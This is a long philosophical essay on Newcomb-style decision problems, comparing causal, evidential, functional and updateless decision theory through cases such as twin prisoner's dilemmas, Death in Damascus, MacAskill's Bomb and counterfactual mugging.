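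Arbital therefore measures the predictor's accuracy only by people who saw a full box. Some who saw an empty one have been indignant, sure that they would have left the $1,000 behind if the million had been there. They are probably wrong about themselves, given the predictor's record in the cases that can be checked. Arbital also lets the predictor make occasional mistakes, so that taking both boxes is not visibly impossible for an agent who sees a full one.

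If the predictor is infallible, anyone who sees a full box will take only that box. The table suggests that this is because his infallibility limits which agents end up in which situations, not because seeing the money removes an agent's power to take the other box as well. Nothing stops an agent whose policy is to take both boxes when she sees the million from doing so, but the predictor never shows her a full box. Claim (b), that each act is within an agent's power whatever decision procedure she runs, raises the question of whether an agent with a one-boxer's policy could still take both.

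A visible forecast can also reveal facts about the world outside the game. Arbital credits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota with noticing a way to profit from this. Suppose the agent has until the evening to choose. She resolves that, on seeing a full box, she will take one box if the S&P 500 share index rises that day and both if it doesn't. A full box then tells her that the index will probably rise, and she can buy shares in the morning. This works only if the predictor can foresee both the stock market and her choice, which is an extreme case of the requirement that *How to formalize predictors* was meant to avoid.

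### Defying a known forecast

Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a case similar to the defiant policy in the table, in which a machine predicts people's behaviour with 99% accuracy. If someone tells Bob that he is at least 50% likely to do something, he doesn't do it, and if they tell him that he is less than 50% likely to do it, he does. The machine predicts Bob well as long as he doesn't see its predictions. Researchers then ask the machine what Bob will do if they show him its answer.

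Askell identifies three assumptions that cannot all be true:

- *Prediction*: there is a process that accurately predicts the outcome of any process.
- *Rebellion*: there is a process that, when given a prediction of its behaviour, always does something else.
- *Co-implementation*: someone successfully runs the two together, so that the rebel receives the predictor's output.

People give up different assumptions in similar puzzles. Alan Turing's halting problem is to find a program that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. The standard conclusion is that no such program exists, which corresponds to rejecting Prediction. In the grandfather paradox, a time traveller sets out to kill his own grandfather. Most people conclude that he cannot succeed, which corresponds to rejecting Rebellion.

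Rebellion is hard to reject in Bob's case. He may be unable to surprise himself if he always knows what he is about to do just before he does it, but nothing similar stops him from reading a screen and doing the opposite. Askell finds it unsatisfactory to reject Co-implementation by supposing that the machine breaks down whenever the researchers try the experiment, because the argument shows that the two processes could never run together, even if nobody ever tries. She is most willing to give up Prediction. An agent who is free to choose will then sometimes be impossible to predict accurately, even with full information about him and no randomness in his decision procedure. She doesn't find this very worrying, since it happens when the prediction itself affects what he does.

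Levi's thesis is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Askell's conclusion does allow a deliberating person to assign probabilities to her own options in most cases, but it also applies to predictions by other people.

Her result shows a limit on prediction, but it gives little support to the idea that rebels have a special kind of freedom. An engineer could build a lamp that receives a forecast of whether it will be on in a minute and then does the opposite. No forecast the lamp receives can be correct. Yet the lamp is a simple deterministic device, and an engineer who keeps the forecast from it can predict its behavior perfectly.

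Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, draw a much bigger conclusion from a similar argument. Suppose an algorithm *A* can predict whether any agent will choose 0 or 1. One can then write a program *R* that takes a program's description, uses *A* to predict what that program will output when given its own description, and outputs the opposite. When *R* is given its own description, any prediction *A* makes about *R* will be wrong, so *A* can avoid the contradiction only by running forever without giving an answer. Nayakar and Srikanth infer that free will is an uncomputable process that lies outside physics, and that AI systems cannot simulate it. But *R* is a program, and the proof shows that no single algorithm can predict everything that programs do, which would be true even if nobody had free will.

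Newcomb's predictor does not need such an algorithm, because he has to forecast only one choice by one person and he keeps the forecast to himself. The opaque box prevents the agent from rebelling like Bob, at least if she can't work out the forecast herself.

Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, argues that the ordinary problem contains the same kind of self-reference, even though the agent cannot see the forecast. He follows Richard Jeffrey, who by 2004 no longer regarded it as a genuine decision problem and compared it to M. C. Escher's drawing of a staircase that climbs forever and returns to its starting point. Slezak attributes the illusion to what the agent wants. She wants to choose the opposite of whatever the predictor forecasts, but the predictor forecasts whatever she chooses, so she wants to choose the opposite of whatever she chooses. This resembles the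 Liar paradox, about a sentence that says of itself that it is false. In his view, the predictor only reflects the agent's own choice, so she is really playing a game against herself. He concludes that neither CDT nor EDT can supply the right choice, because there isn't one.

This fairly describes the defiant agent with transparent boxes, but most two-boxers do not want to do the opposite of what the predictor forecast. They want to take both boxes whatever the forecast, and the table shows that this policy has a consistent outcome. Slezak's formula fits someone who hopes that a perfect predictor will expect her to take one box and that she will then take both. The same hope would involve no contradiction in the version Slezak discusses, where the predictor is right 95% of the time, so about one two-boxer in twenty should find the million.

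Slezak also proposes a laboratory version. Electrodes on a person's scalp can detect brain activity that begins about 400 milliseconds before she is conscious of deciding to act. A computer could use this signal to put the million in the box or leave it empty before she was aware of her decision. He thinks she would face exactly the same problem as Newcomb's agent. That depends on whether the signal comes before her decision or is the beginning of it. If it is the beginning, her decision causes the contents of the box, and even a causal decision theorist can recommend taking only that box.

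## Choosing the output of a decision procedure instead of an act

Newcomb's predictor made his forecast before the agent began to deliberate, so he cannot have detected her decision in progress, as Slezak's electrodes might. But he may have worked through the procedure she uses to decide. FDT and UDT are built around this possibility.

### The formal rules

EDT, CDT and FDT all tell an agent to choose the act with the highest expected value. They differ in what she supposes when she evaluates an act *a*. Yudkowsky and Soares write *V* for the value of the outcome and *x* for what she has observed:

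- EDT: E(*V* | act = *a*, observation = *x*)
- CDT: E(*V* | do(act = *a*), observation = *x*)
- FDT: E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

In the last line, *P* stands for the agent's probabilities and *G* for a graph of what depends on what. FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) is the act that this same formula returns for those inputs. The "do" is Pearl's intervention, but the agent now applies it to the result of a calculation instead of to her bodily movement. In FDT, unlike in CDT, the agent does not revise her probabilities after observing *x*. Her observation only determines which calculation's result she varies.

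The formula refers to its own result, which looks circular. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the agent needs only a variable for the result and need not know its value before comparing the options.

An ordinary causal graph has no node for the result of a calculation. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a blog post about a forerunner of FDT, Yudkowsky argued for adding one. Suppose that a calculator on Mars and another on Venus are both set to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who knows the exact initial state of each knows everything about their causes, so by the usual rules for causal graphs, she should learn nothing more about one display from seeing the other. Yet if she sees 56,088 on Mars, she will expect 56,088 on Venus. She did not know the product beforehand, and the graph can represent it as a common parent of both displays.

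This is a good reason to include the extra entry, but it concerns only evidence. Someone who learns the product of two numbers from a calculator does not control that product. FDT also needs the claim that when the calculation is the agent's own decision, she may treat its result as up to her.

UDT evaluates a policy *π* instead of an act:

- UDT: E(*V* | do(policy = *π*))

The probabilities here are the ones she had before observing anything. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) define FDT by this formula. They say that UDT and FDT are hard to compare because neither has a full formal definition, but that both seem to rely on the same notion of dependence.

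### Two copies of one program

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two agents who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and each cares only about her own money. Let the agents be two copies of one program, each with accurate information about the set-up. The table shows what one copy receives:

| | The other copy cooperates | The other copy defects |
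|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with cooperating in place of one-boxing. Let *F* be the result that the program's decision function returns when given a description of this game. Both acts depend on it:

- *F* → this copy's act → payoff
- *F* → the other copy's act → payoff

A program that follows FDT then reasons as follows:

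1. Suppose that *F* is "cooperate".
2. This copy's act depends on *F*, so this copy cooperates.
3. The other copy's act also depends on *F*, so the other copy cooperates.
4. The payoff is $1,000,000.
5. Suppose instead that *F* is "defect". Both copies then defect, and the payoff is $1,000.
6. The first payoff is larger, so return "cooperate".

The machine in the other room goes through the same steps, and each copy receives $1,000,000.

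A program that follows CDT varies only its own act when it compares its options. It assigns the same probability to the other copy's cooperation whether it is evaluating cooperating or defecting, so it calculates that defecting is worth $1,000 more. Both copies therefore defect and each receive $1,000. If the program starts 99% confident that the other copy will defect, it values cooperating at only $10,000, even though a copy that cooperates is certain to receive $1,000,000.

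The copying need not be reliable. Suppose there is only a chance *r* that the other room contains a copy, and that otherwise it contains a stranger who cooperates with probability *k* whatever the program does:

- Cooperate: *r* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *r*) × *k* × $1,000,000
- Defect: (1 − *r*) × *k* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Cooperating is better under FDT whenever *r* is above 0.001. This matches the 50.05% accuracy threshold for Newcomb's problem, since a predictor who tracks the agent one time in a thousand and otherwise tosses a coin is right that often.

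### Choosing a policy is not enough

MacDermott and colleagues show that choosing a general rule instead of a single act is not what makes the program cooperate. Their graphs have one variable for the agent's decision and another for her decision rule, which fixes how she responds to whatever she observes. An agent can therefore intervene on her rule without intervening directly on her act.

But there are two ways to understand an intervention on a program's rule. One could suppose that the source code compiles differently on this machine, which would leave the machine in the other room as it was. Or one could suppose that the same code compiles differently wherever anyone runs it. MacDermott and colleagues call the first a physical notion of causation and the second a logical one. They apply the first to a version of CDT that chooses rules, and the second to FDT:

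| What the agent supposes she sets | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Her act (CDT) | Two boxes | Defect |
| Her own decision rule, physically (updateless CDT) | One box | Defect |
| Her decision rule wherever it runs (FDT) | One box | Cooperate |

The middle row gives different answers because the predictor bases his forecast on the agent's rule, while nothing on one machine affects how code compiles on another. But its one-boxing relies on a questionable assumption about time. A rule can physically influence a forecast only if it was in place beforehand, and the agent is now choosing after the forecast.

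MacDermott and colleagues also explain how one could discover the effects of each intervention. For CDT, an experimenter could randomly assign acts to similar agents, as long as no predictor foresaw the assignments. For updateless CDT, the experimenter could assign decision rules instead. But nobody has said, even in principle, what experiment would show how the world would differ if one piece of code had a different output everywhere. The answer seems obvious in the twins' case because the problem's description supplies it.

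### From a free act to a free output

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, rely openly on the agent's freedom when they explain why she should cooperate with her twin. Their argument runs:

1. She is free either to cooperate or to defect.
2. So she has control over the output of her algorithm.
3. Her twin's algorithm is the same algorithm.
4. So she has control over the output of her twin's algorithm.

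Step 1 is claim (a), that each act on the list is within the agent's power. Causal decision theorists accept it too, but they add that the twin's act would have been the same whatever the agent did, which corresponds to claim (c) about the forecast. Soares and Levinstein reject this second claim. They locate the agent's freedom in her algorithm instead of her act, and then extend it to everything that depends on the algorithm.

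In one of their examples, Death tells a woman that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already predicted where she will be, and he is never wrong. She can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo or pay to climb Mount Olympus, where anyone who dies gets to talk to the gods. She values the results as follows:

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
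| Go to Aleppo | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Olympus is the worst choice in every column, so a follower of CDT never climbs it. She dies in one of the cities and gets nothing. A follower of FDT supposes that Death's prediction varies with the output of her algorithm, so she compares 0 for each city with 500 for Olympus, and climbs it. Both believe that they can go to any of the three places, but they disagree about whether Death would have gone to whichever one they chose.

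The argument that the agent controls her twin also implies that the twin controls her. Control usually runs in one direction, as when a driver controls a car, so it seems more accurate to say that one algorithm determines what both do and that neither controls the other. An opponent can also reverse the argument, starting from the premise that nobody controls the output of a fixed function, because it has only one output for a given input. The agent's act is that output, so on this view she was never free to choose between her options.

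Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT has the same difficulty. In a deterministic world, an agent can physically perform only one act, yet causal decision theorists tell her to compare several. Yudkowsky and Soares think that any principled objection to controlling a function's output would also count against controlling one's act in such a world. This is a fair answer to a causal decision theorist who accepts determinism. But a different output is still harder to understand than a different act, because a different act would have been possible with a different past or different laws, while a different output is impossible whatever the past and the laws are. Whether it makes sense to suppose a different output at all is a separate problem.

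They also object that CDT has agents imagine something incoherent. When a two-boxer pictures herself taking one box, they say, she changes her act but holds her decision function fixed, as if a working calculator could show 3159 for a sum that still equals 7336. This objection attributes to CDT claim (b), that each act is within her power whatever decision procedure she runs. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, denies that CDT needs this claim. He suggests that in the imagined case her decision function returns one-boxing too. If he is right, both sides can let the procedure's output vary with the act, and they disagree only about whether the forecast also varies.

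### The agent as her procedure

Some defenders of FDT answer the question of what is free by identifying the agent with her decision procedure. Suppose someone enters 71 + 12 into a calculator and it shows 83. The state of its circuits explains how the number came to be on the screen, but arithmetic determines that the answer is 83. An abacus or a person with a pencil would also get 83, and any device that got 84 would be faulty.

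On this view, a choice works in the same way. An agent's brain carries out her decision procedure, and the predictor may carry it out too, but the procedure determines the output. If she is that procedure, then she determines the output, and the procedure doesn't constrain her because she isn't separate from it.

The agent's surroundings still influence which decision procedure she has. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky explains that education and upbringing determine which person makes a decision, but the decision is up to that person. Correspondingly, in his theory the agent treats the starting state of her calculation as known and varies only the result.

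Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar division in their version of the smoking problem, where the common cause of smoking and cancer is a lesion that makes people love smoking. The lesion determines whether someone runs the decision function of a person who loves smoking or of one who doesn't. Let *p* be an agent's probability that she has the lesion, and suppose she values smoking at $1,000. When she supposes that the smoking-lover's function returns "smoke", *p* stays the same because the lesion does not depend on what the function returns, so smoking is better by *p* × $1,000. Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, based his forecast on the function's result.

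An obvious weakness of the calculator comparison is that a calculator doesn't consider 83 and 84 before showing one of them, while a decision procedure represents several options and its result depends on how they compare. If the twins' game paid each copy $2,000,000 for mutual defection, the program that follows FDT would return "defect". Its output therefore depends on the payoffs, but this doesn't show that the program could have returned "defect" in the original game.

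### Controlling what one does not cause

The twins also provide an argument that people can control things they do not cause. Imagine two copies of a deterministic program in identical simulated rooms, light-years apart, each with a pen and paper. If one copy draws a horse, so does the other, long before any signal could pass between them. Neither copy could make the drawings differ, even for a large prize, but each can draw whatever it likes. A copy that wants there to be a horse on the distant page can therefore get one by drawing a horse itself.

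Someone who believes in both free choice and determinism already accepts that the past has fixed what she will do tomorrow and that she still decides it. Her decision doesn't change tomorrow from one thing into another, just as the copy's drawing doesn't change the distant page. On this argument, if she can decide what a fixed future contains, it is hard to see why she could not also decide what a distant page or an earlier forecast contains.

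The two pages never differ, so it would be a mistake for a copy to plan on their differing, even if "control" is the wrong word for what is only a correlation. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still ask what would have been on the distant page if this copy had drawn a cow. David Lewis's account of counterfactuals suggests that there would still have been a horse, because a small miracle would have occurred in this room and not in the other. FDT instead supposes that the program had a different result, so there is a cow on both pages. The example makes Lewis's answer look strange, because it evaluates a choice by imagining a malfunction, but does not prove the answer false.

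### The whole person and the part that decides

Nobody has an exact copy, but Newcomb's predictor doesn't need one because he only has to foresee which boxes the agent will take. To do that, he may need to understand only a small part of her. Some defenders of FDT therefore distinguish a person from the decision algorithm within her.

Suppose two strangers play a simple game in which both do best if they cooperate. Each does the same short calculation, and both cooperate. It would be odd to say that one stranger controlled the other, because the calculation they share determined what both did. If they had to draw pictures to amuse a child, their drawings would not match, because a drawing depends on much more about the person who makes it.

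Suppose a gambler divides 91 by 7 to decide how to bet, and a student later does the same division as one step in testing whether 91 is prime. The division explains the gambler's bet, but the student's work does not. Similarly, the predictor put the million in the box because an algorithm returned "one box". The predictor examined only that algorithm, which is a small part of the woman who follows it today.

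This makes control over the past seem less mysterious, but it complicates the claim that an agent is her procedure. If the algorithm is only one part of her, the rest of her cannot change what it returns, and it may seem that the algorithm controls her after all. A defender of the claim can reply that this depends on the person. When someone is still torn over Newcomb's problem, her temperament, her memories and the arguments she has just heard affect the result, so her procedure includes most of what she is. Someone who has thought the problem through may follow a rule that ignores nearly all of this, but she follows it because she approves of it.

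However, approving of a procedure is different from being that procedure. A man who is convinced that he should take both boxes, but takes one out of a habit he dislikes, has some reason to feel that his procedure went against his own judgment. Identifying agents with their procedures works best when their decisions match what they think on reflection.

### Whether an unavoidable output is a choice

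Critics object that this view gives the agent an output but not a choice. If her procedure can return only "defect", telling it to return "cooperate" seems as pointless as telling 71 + 12 to equal 84. This objection is harder to answer than the similar one about prediction, because here mathematics, and not merely the exact state of her brain, rules out the alternative.

Advice can be useful even to an agent whose decision procedure is fixed, partly because it changes the procedure's input. A student who hears an argument for cooperating then runs her procedure on different information, and it may return a different act. The advice can work without changing which act the procedure returns for any given input.

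This doesn't explain how she could have been wrong to defect before she heard the argument. FDT's defenders can say that she ran a function that served her goals worse than another would have. Critics can agree, because a two-boxer can accept that it is better to have been built as a one-boxer. But they reply that this evaluates the agent's design, which she did not choose. If a choice requires an alternative that was really possible, the critics are right, but then a deterministic follower of CDT has no choices either. If a choice only has to come from the agent's own weighing of her options, her output counts as one even though it could not have been different. This leaves open whether someone with a worse design can adopt a better one.

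### What the agent should suppose

Schwarz would have the agent suppose only that she is the kind of agent who chooses a given act. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares have a reason for making her suppose a mathematical falsehood instead, but says they do not give it.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. She works out how well she would do with each function on a list and imitates the best. Yudkowsky and Soares object that Newcomb's predictor forecasts the output of her actual function, *d*. If she imagines running another function, *f*, she must also imagine that the predictor treats *d* as if it behaved like *f*, so she is again supposing something impossible.

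This objection depends on how one describes the predictor. If he studies one particular function, a change in the agent doesn't change his forecast. But if he studies whichever agent will face the boxes, he would have studied the different agent and made a different forecast, which doesn't require anything impossible. Schwarz's supposition therefore seems adequate for Newcomb's problem, as long as the agent holds fixed that the predictor is good at predicting what she does.

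If an agent imagines being someone who cooperates, it is less clear what this implies about her twin. If she holds fixed that the other player is her copy, the other player cooperates too. If she holds fixed the program that the other player actually runs, she has only imagined that they are no longer twins. If two programmers who never met happened to write the same function, nothing about one agent's character gives her a reason to imagine that the other's is different. FDT avoids these questions by varying the function itself, which changes every copy at once. This is an advantage of the impossible supposition, but FDT still needs an account of what else would be different.

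Soares and Levinstein come close to Schwarz's suggestion when they discuss the button that kills all psychopaths. They assume that being a psychopath is a matter of how one would act in various circumstances, which one's algorithm determines. Setting the algorithm's output then changes "what kind of person you are" as well as what you do. The agent leaves the button alone because if she pressed it, she would be a psychopath. They acknowledge that one could instead model psychopathy as a condition that influences her act but doesn't depend on her algorithm. One has to choose between these models before FDT can be used to decide whether to press the button.

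Schwarz thinks that varying the function everywhere goes too far. He imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. The man believes that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children. If he supposed only that he himself was the kind of person who remains childless, he could hold his father's decision fixed and have the happier life.

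Defenders of FDT cannot easily dismiss this case, because it is structured like the twin case. The father and son run the same function on the same problem, and the son treats his father's choice as varying with his own. The cases differ in that the son already knows what his father did.

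## Choosing after the outcome is already visible

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a starker case than Schwarz's father-and-son example. MacAskill's agent can see what the predictor has done, and she will die if she follows FDT.

### The bomb in the left-hand box

An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of her to predict her choice. He put a bomb in Left if he predicted she would take Right, and left the box empty if he predicted she would take Left. He errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions. He left a note explaining that he predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life. She is the last person in the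 universe and will never face another predictor, so she has no reputation to protect.

According to MacAskill, a follower of FDT takes Left. She reasons that if her procedure returned "Left", it would also have returned "Left" in the simulation, so there would be no bomb and she would save $100. Followers of CDT and EDT both take Right, in EDT's case because taking Left would be terrible news once the agent has seen the bomb.

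The case for Left comes from comparing policies before anyone looks in the boxes. Let *D* be the disvalue of her death in dollars. If her policy is to take Left, she dies only when the predictor errs, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁴. If her policy is to take Right, she always pays. The expected costs are:

- Take Left: 10⁻²⁴ × *D*
- Take Right: $100

Left is cheaper as long as *D* is below $10²⁶, which is roughly a trillion years of the world's current economic output. If she values her life at $10 million, the policy of taking Left has an expected cost of $10⁻¹⁷. Someone who gave death an infinite disvalue would prefer Right, but she also could not justify crossing a road to collect $100, because crossing carries some risk of death.

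The case for Right uses the same prices and a different probability. The agent can see the bomb, so its probability is one:

- Take Left: *D*
- Take Right: $100

Right is now cheaper as long as she values her life at more than $100.

MacAskill thinks that every plausible decision theory must agree with the second calculation, because of a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain which state the world is in and what each act would yield, she should choose the act that yields the most. She doesn't need expected values, which are a way of dealing with uncertainty. Some philosophers hold that nobody should be completely certain of anything learned by observation. MacAskill replies that people may be certain of whatever counts as their evidence, and that a similar principle would cover agents who are almost certain.

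The horror of the example may influence people's judgement. One reader of MacAskill's essay suggested replacing death with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average, while a policy of taking Right costs $100. But once the agent sees that the fine is in Left, taking Left costs her $1,000 and taking Right costs $100. The two calculations still conflict, but taking Left no longer seems mad.

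### What the simulation sees

Wei Dai, who first sketched UDT, pointed out in a comment on MacAskill's essay that the case does not specify what the simulated agent sees. Suppose the simulated agent sees an empty left-hand box. She will take it, as anyone would, so the predictor will leave the real box empty unless he makes a mistake. A real agent who sees a bomb therefore knows that the predictor has made a mistake. Her willingness to take Right when she sees a bomb gave him no reason to plant it, and UDT, like MacAskill, recommends that she take Right.

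The conflict arises only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb. The predictor's forecast then depends on how she responds to it. The table assumes that everyone takes Left when it is empty:

| Response to a visible bomb | Expected cost if the simulated agent sees an empty box | Expected cost if the simulated agent sees a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | 10⁻²⁴ × *D* | 10⁻²⁴ × *D* |
| Take Right | 10⁻²⁴ × $100 | About $100 |

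In the second version, though, it is hard to see how the agent can be certain of what will happen to her, because the simulated agent has the same evidence as the real one and would be wrong to conclude that Left will burn her to death. Another comment on the essay goes further and argues that an agent who is sure to take Left should think she is almost certainly the simulated one, because the simulated agent always sees a bomb and the real one sees it only if the predictor errs. If she is the simulated one, taking Left would hurt nobody and save the real agent $100.

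Wei Dai thinks that a selfish agent could still prefer Right. If she is in the simulation, it will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, Left will kill her. UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without regard to which person in them the agent is. A selfish agent might have wanted to commit to Left before she opened her eyes. Wei Dai replies that she could say she never made that commitment, and he is not sure how to answer her.

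MacAskill could avoid these complications by having the predictor examine the agent's brain without simulating her, so that she would know she was real. FDT would still recommend Left, as long as the examination revealed what her decision function returns when she sees a bomb.

### How rarely Left-takers meet the bomb

In *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, the blogger Heighn (2021) accepts that FDT recommends Left and argues that this is the right choice. If a trillion trillion people with a policy of taking Left met the predictor, about one would burn to death and the others would pay nothing. If they all had a policy of taking Right instead, each would pay $100. Heighn borrows a comparison from Vaniver, another of MacAskill's commenters, to argue that condemning the policy because of the one death is like calling airline passengers foolish because their plane happened to crash.

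However, the passengers did not know that their plane would crash, whereas MacAskill's agent knows about the bomb. She is more like someone who learns at the gate that the plane will crash and boards it anyway because flying is usually safe. Abram Demski, who has worked on UDT, similarly compares an objection to Left with a gambler's complaint about losing a bet at excellent odds, in his comments on MacAskill's essay. But the gambler can no longer change the bet, while the agent has not yet taken a box.

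Demski also argues, more generally, that a decision problem should come with some account of how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do across that whole process. In Bomb, the process includes the prediction, and it almost never puts a Left-taker in front of a bomb. This is a reasonable way to test designs for agents, but it is less clear why the agent herself should care about the process once she knows how it turned out.

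Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Heighn's post, thinks the two sides interpret the problem differently. Most readers assume the situation described is real. A follower of UDT instead asks what the agent would do if she saw a bomb, which has an answer even if she never sees one, because a predictor can run her procedure on that input. Her answer helps determine which situations occur. A critic replied that anything happening to an agent is real by definition. Nesov answered that the agent can't conclude that something is happening just from seeing it, because someone who evaluated her procedure on the same input would find it "seeing" the same thing.

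Nesov's point explains how a policy of taking Left can be good, but an agent who follows it can still face a bomb, because the predictor can make mistakes. MacAskill stipulates that the bomb is there, and it will go off if the agent takes Left. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes two ways defenders of FDT present the choice. Some say there would have been no bomb if she had taken Left, which seems to involve changing the past. Others say she must be in the one world where the predictor erred, and that by taking Left she helps 999,999,999,999,999,999,999,999 other versions of herself. The post objects that there is no reason to think these other versions exist. It also reports that Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, called the recommendation to take Left "insane".

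Seeing the bomb should also change what the agent believes about herself. Suppose that before looking she was 99.9% confident that she would take Left even if she saw a bomb. The probability of seeing one was 10⁻²⁴ if she would then take Left, and close to one if she would take Right. So after seeing it, she should think the odds are about 10²¹ to one that she will take Right, leaving aside the possibility that the bomb is a fake. (Levi would deny that she can have such a probability while she is deciding.) A follower of FDT who sees the bomb therefore has excellent evidence that she does not follow it reliably, although nothing in this calculation prevents her from taking Left.

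The rarity of the bomb is a good reason to want a policy of taking Left. It is a reason to take Left with the bomb in view only if an agent has reason to carry out a good policy even when doing so is disastrous. MacAskill denies that agents have such a reason.

### Whether a follower of FDT is free to take Right

In an online argument about Bomb, a critic of FDT stated the free-choice premise directly, saying that the agent is free to take Right and live, whatever her decision theory prescribes. A defender replied that she has in effect chosen in advance, because the predictor simulated the procedure she uses to make such choices. The defender added that an artificial agent running a decision theory lacks this freedom, since running a theory means doing what it prescribes. The critic said that this sounded like an argument against running a decision theory. A human facing the boxes could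 take either one, the critic argued, so engineers should build an artificial agent that can do the same and that does take Right.

The critic relies on claim (b), that each act is within the agent's power whatever decision procedure she runs. The defender denies (b) for an agent whose procedure fully implements FDT, as opposed to a person who merely tries to follow it, because such an agent cannot take Right. But a program that implements CDT equally cannot take Left. The defender has explained why an agent that implements FDT would take Left and burn to death, but has given no reason to think that she should take Left.

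The critic's proposal about design confuses being able to take Right with actually taking it. A program that runs FDT can take Right in the sense that it would do so if the numbers were different. For example, if the predictor erred one time in ten and the program valued its survival at $10 million, a policy of taking Left would cost $1 million on average, so the program would take Right. The critic wants a program that takes Right in the case MacAskill describes. Whether an engineer should build one depends on whether the prediction has already been made, even if the engineer follows CDT. Before the prediction, the design will influence what is predicted, and a program that takes Left will almost certainly save $100. After the prediction, the design can no longer influence it, and a program that takes Right is better if there is a bomb.

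Each side also assumes what it needs to prove. The critic infers that the agent should take Right from the claim that she can. This follows only if she should judge her acts by their results, given everything she has observed, which FDT's defenders dispute. The defender says that what matters is which decision theory yields the most overall, and so assumes that the agent should do whatever the best theory prescribes in every case. Someone could accept (b) and still think she ought to take Left, or reject it and still think that a program which takes Left is a bad one.

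The defender also cannot consistently deny the agent's freedom only when she is standing in front of the bomb. If she has no choice at that point because her procedure fixes her act, she had no choice of policy earlier either. Soares and Levinstein avoid this problem by saying that she is free to determine what her algorithm returns. But then she is free to make it return "Right", and a defender has to explain why she should not when she can see the bomb.

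### Trouble for Guaranteed Payoffs

Vaniver objects to Guaranteed Payoffs with a bet on a fair coin. If the agent calls the toss correctly, a good predictor owes her $2, and if she calls it wrongly, she owes him $1. The loser may back out after the toss. When the predictor loses, he pays only if he thinks she would have paid had she lost. If she follows Guaranteed Payoffs, she will back out whenever she loses, since paying costs $1 and backing out costs nothing. The predictor foresees this, so he never pays her. An agent who pays when she loses gains 50 cents on average.

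MacAskill can agree that it is better to be someone who pays. He suggests using CDT to evaluate characters, rules and habits as well as acts, so the right kind of person to be may sometimes perform the wrong act. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog also separates the question of what kind of person to be from the question of how to act, in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, part of a long exchange with Heighn. Heighn, by contrast, thinks the whole purpose of a decision theory is to produce the most value over an agent's lifetime, even if it sometimes recommends acts that look strange.

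Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, suspects that part of this disagreement is about words. Both sides accept that an agent should want to be someone who pays and should commit to paying if she can, but they disagree about whether to call the payment itself rational. He finds Guaranteed Payoffs attractive in the abstract but does not consider violating it a decisive objection to a theory.

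Carlsmith also describes a case in which an agent could agree with everyone about terminology and still not know what to do. Aliens want to take over the world intact. They will stay away if they predict that the agent would press a button that destroys the world if they invaded. She would rather be enslaved than dead, and would much rather be free. The aliens predict that she won't press the button and begin to invade. A firm policy of pressing it would probably have kept them away, but pressing it now would only kill everyone. Carlsmith notes that leaders with nuclear weapons face choices of this kind.

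MacAskill also objects that people who judge policies by their earlier beliefs may ignore what they have since learned. Suppose a woman used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but she has now tasted both and prefers hummus. By her earlier beliefs, avocado is the better choice. Demski replied, in his comments on MacAskill's essay, that a policy can take account of new information. Even by her earlier beliefs, "choose whichever I turn out to prefer" is a better policy than "always choose avocado". The best policy and the best act both lead her to choose hummus, because nobody treats her differently based on what she would have chosen if her tastes had been different.

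### Paying for a prize that can no longer come

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) describes a case in which someone does treat the agent this way. A perfectly honest and reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for money. If it lands heads, he gives her a much larger sum, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on tails. She first hears of the arrangement when Omega tells her that the coin has landed tails. Nesov used $100 and $10,000, but a payment of $10 and a prize of $1,000,000 make the contrast sharper:

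| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $1,000,000 | −$10 | $499,995 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $10, or $499,995. But the agent knows that the coin landed tails, so she will lose $10 if she pays and nothing if she refuses. Nesov adds that she will never meet Omega again. He also stipulates that the coin landed the same way in almost all parallel universes, to rule out the idea that she might be paying to benefit another self in one of them.

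The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* article reports that an agent asked to pay should refuse under both CDT and EDT, and pay under UDT. Under EDT, paying differs from one-boxing in Newcomb's problem because it is evidence only that she will lose $10.

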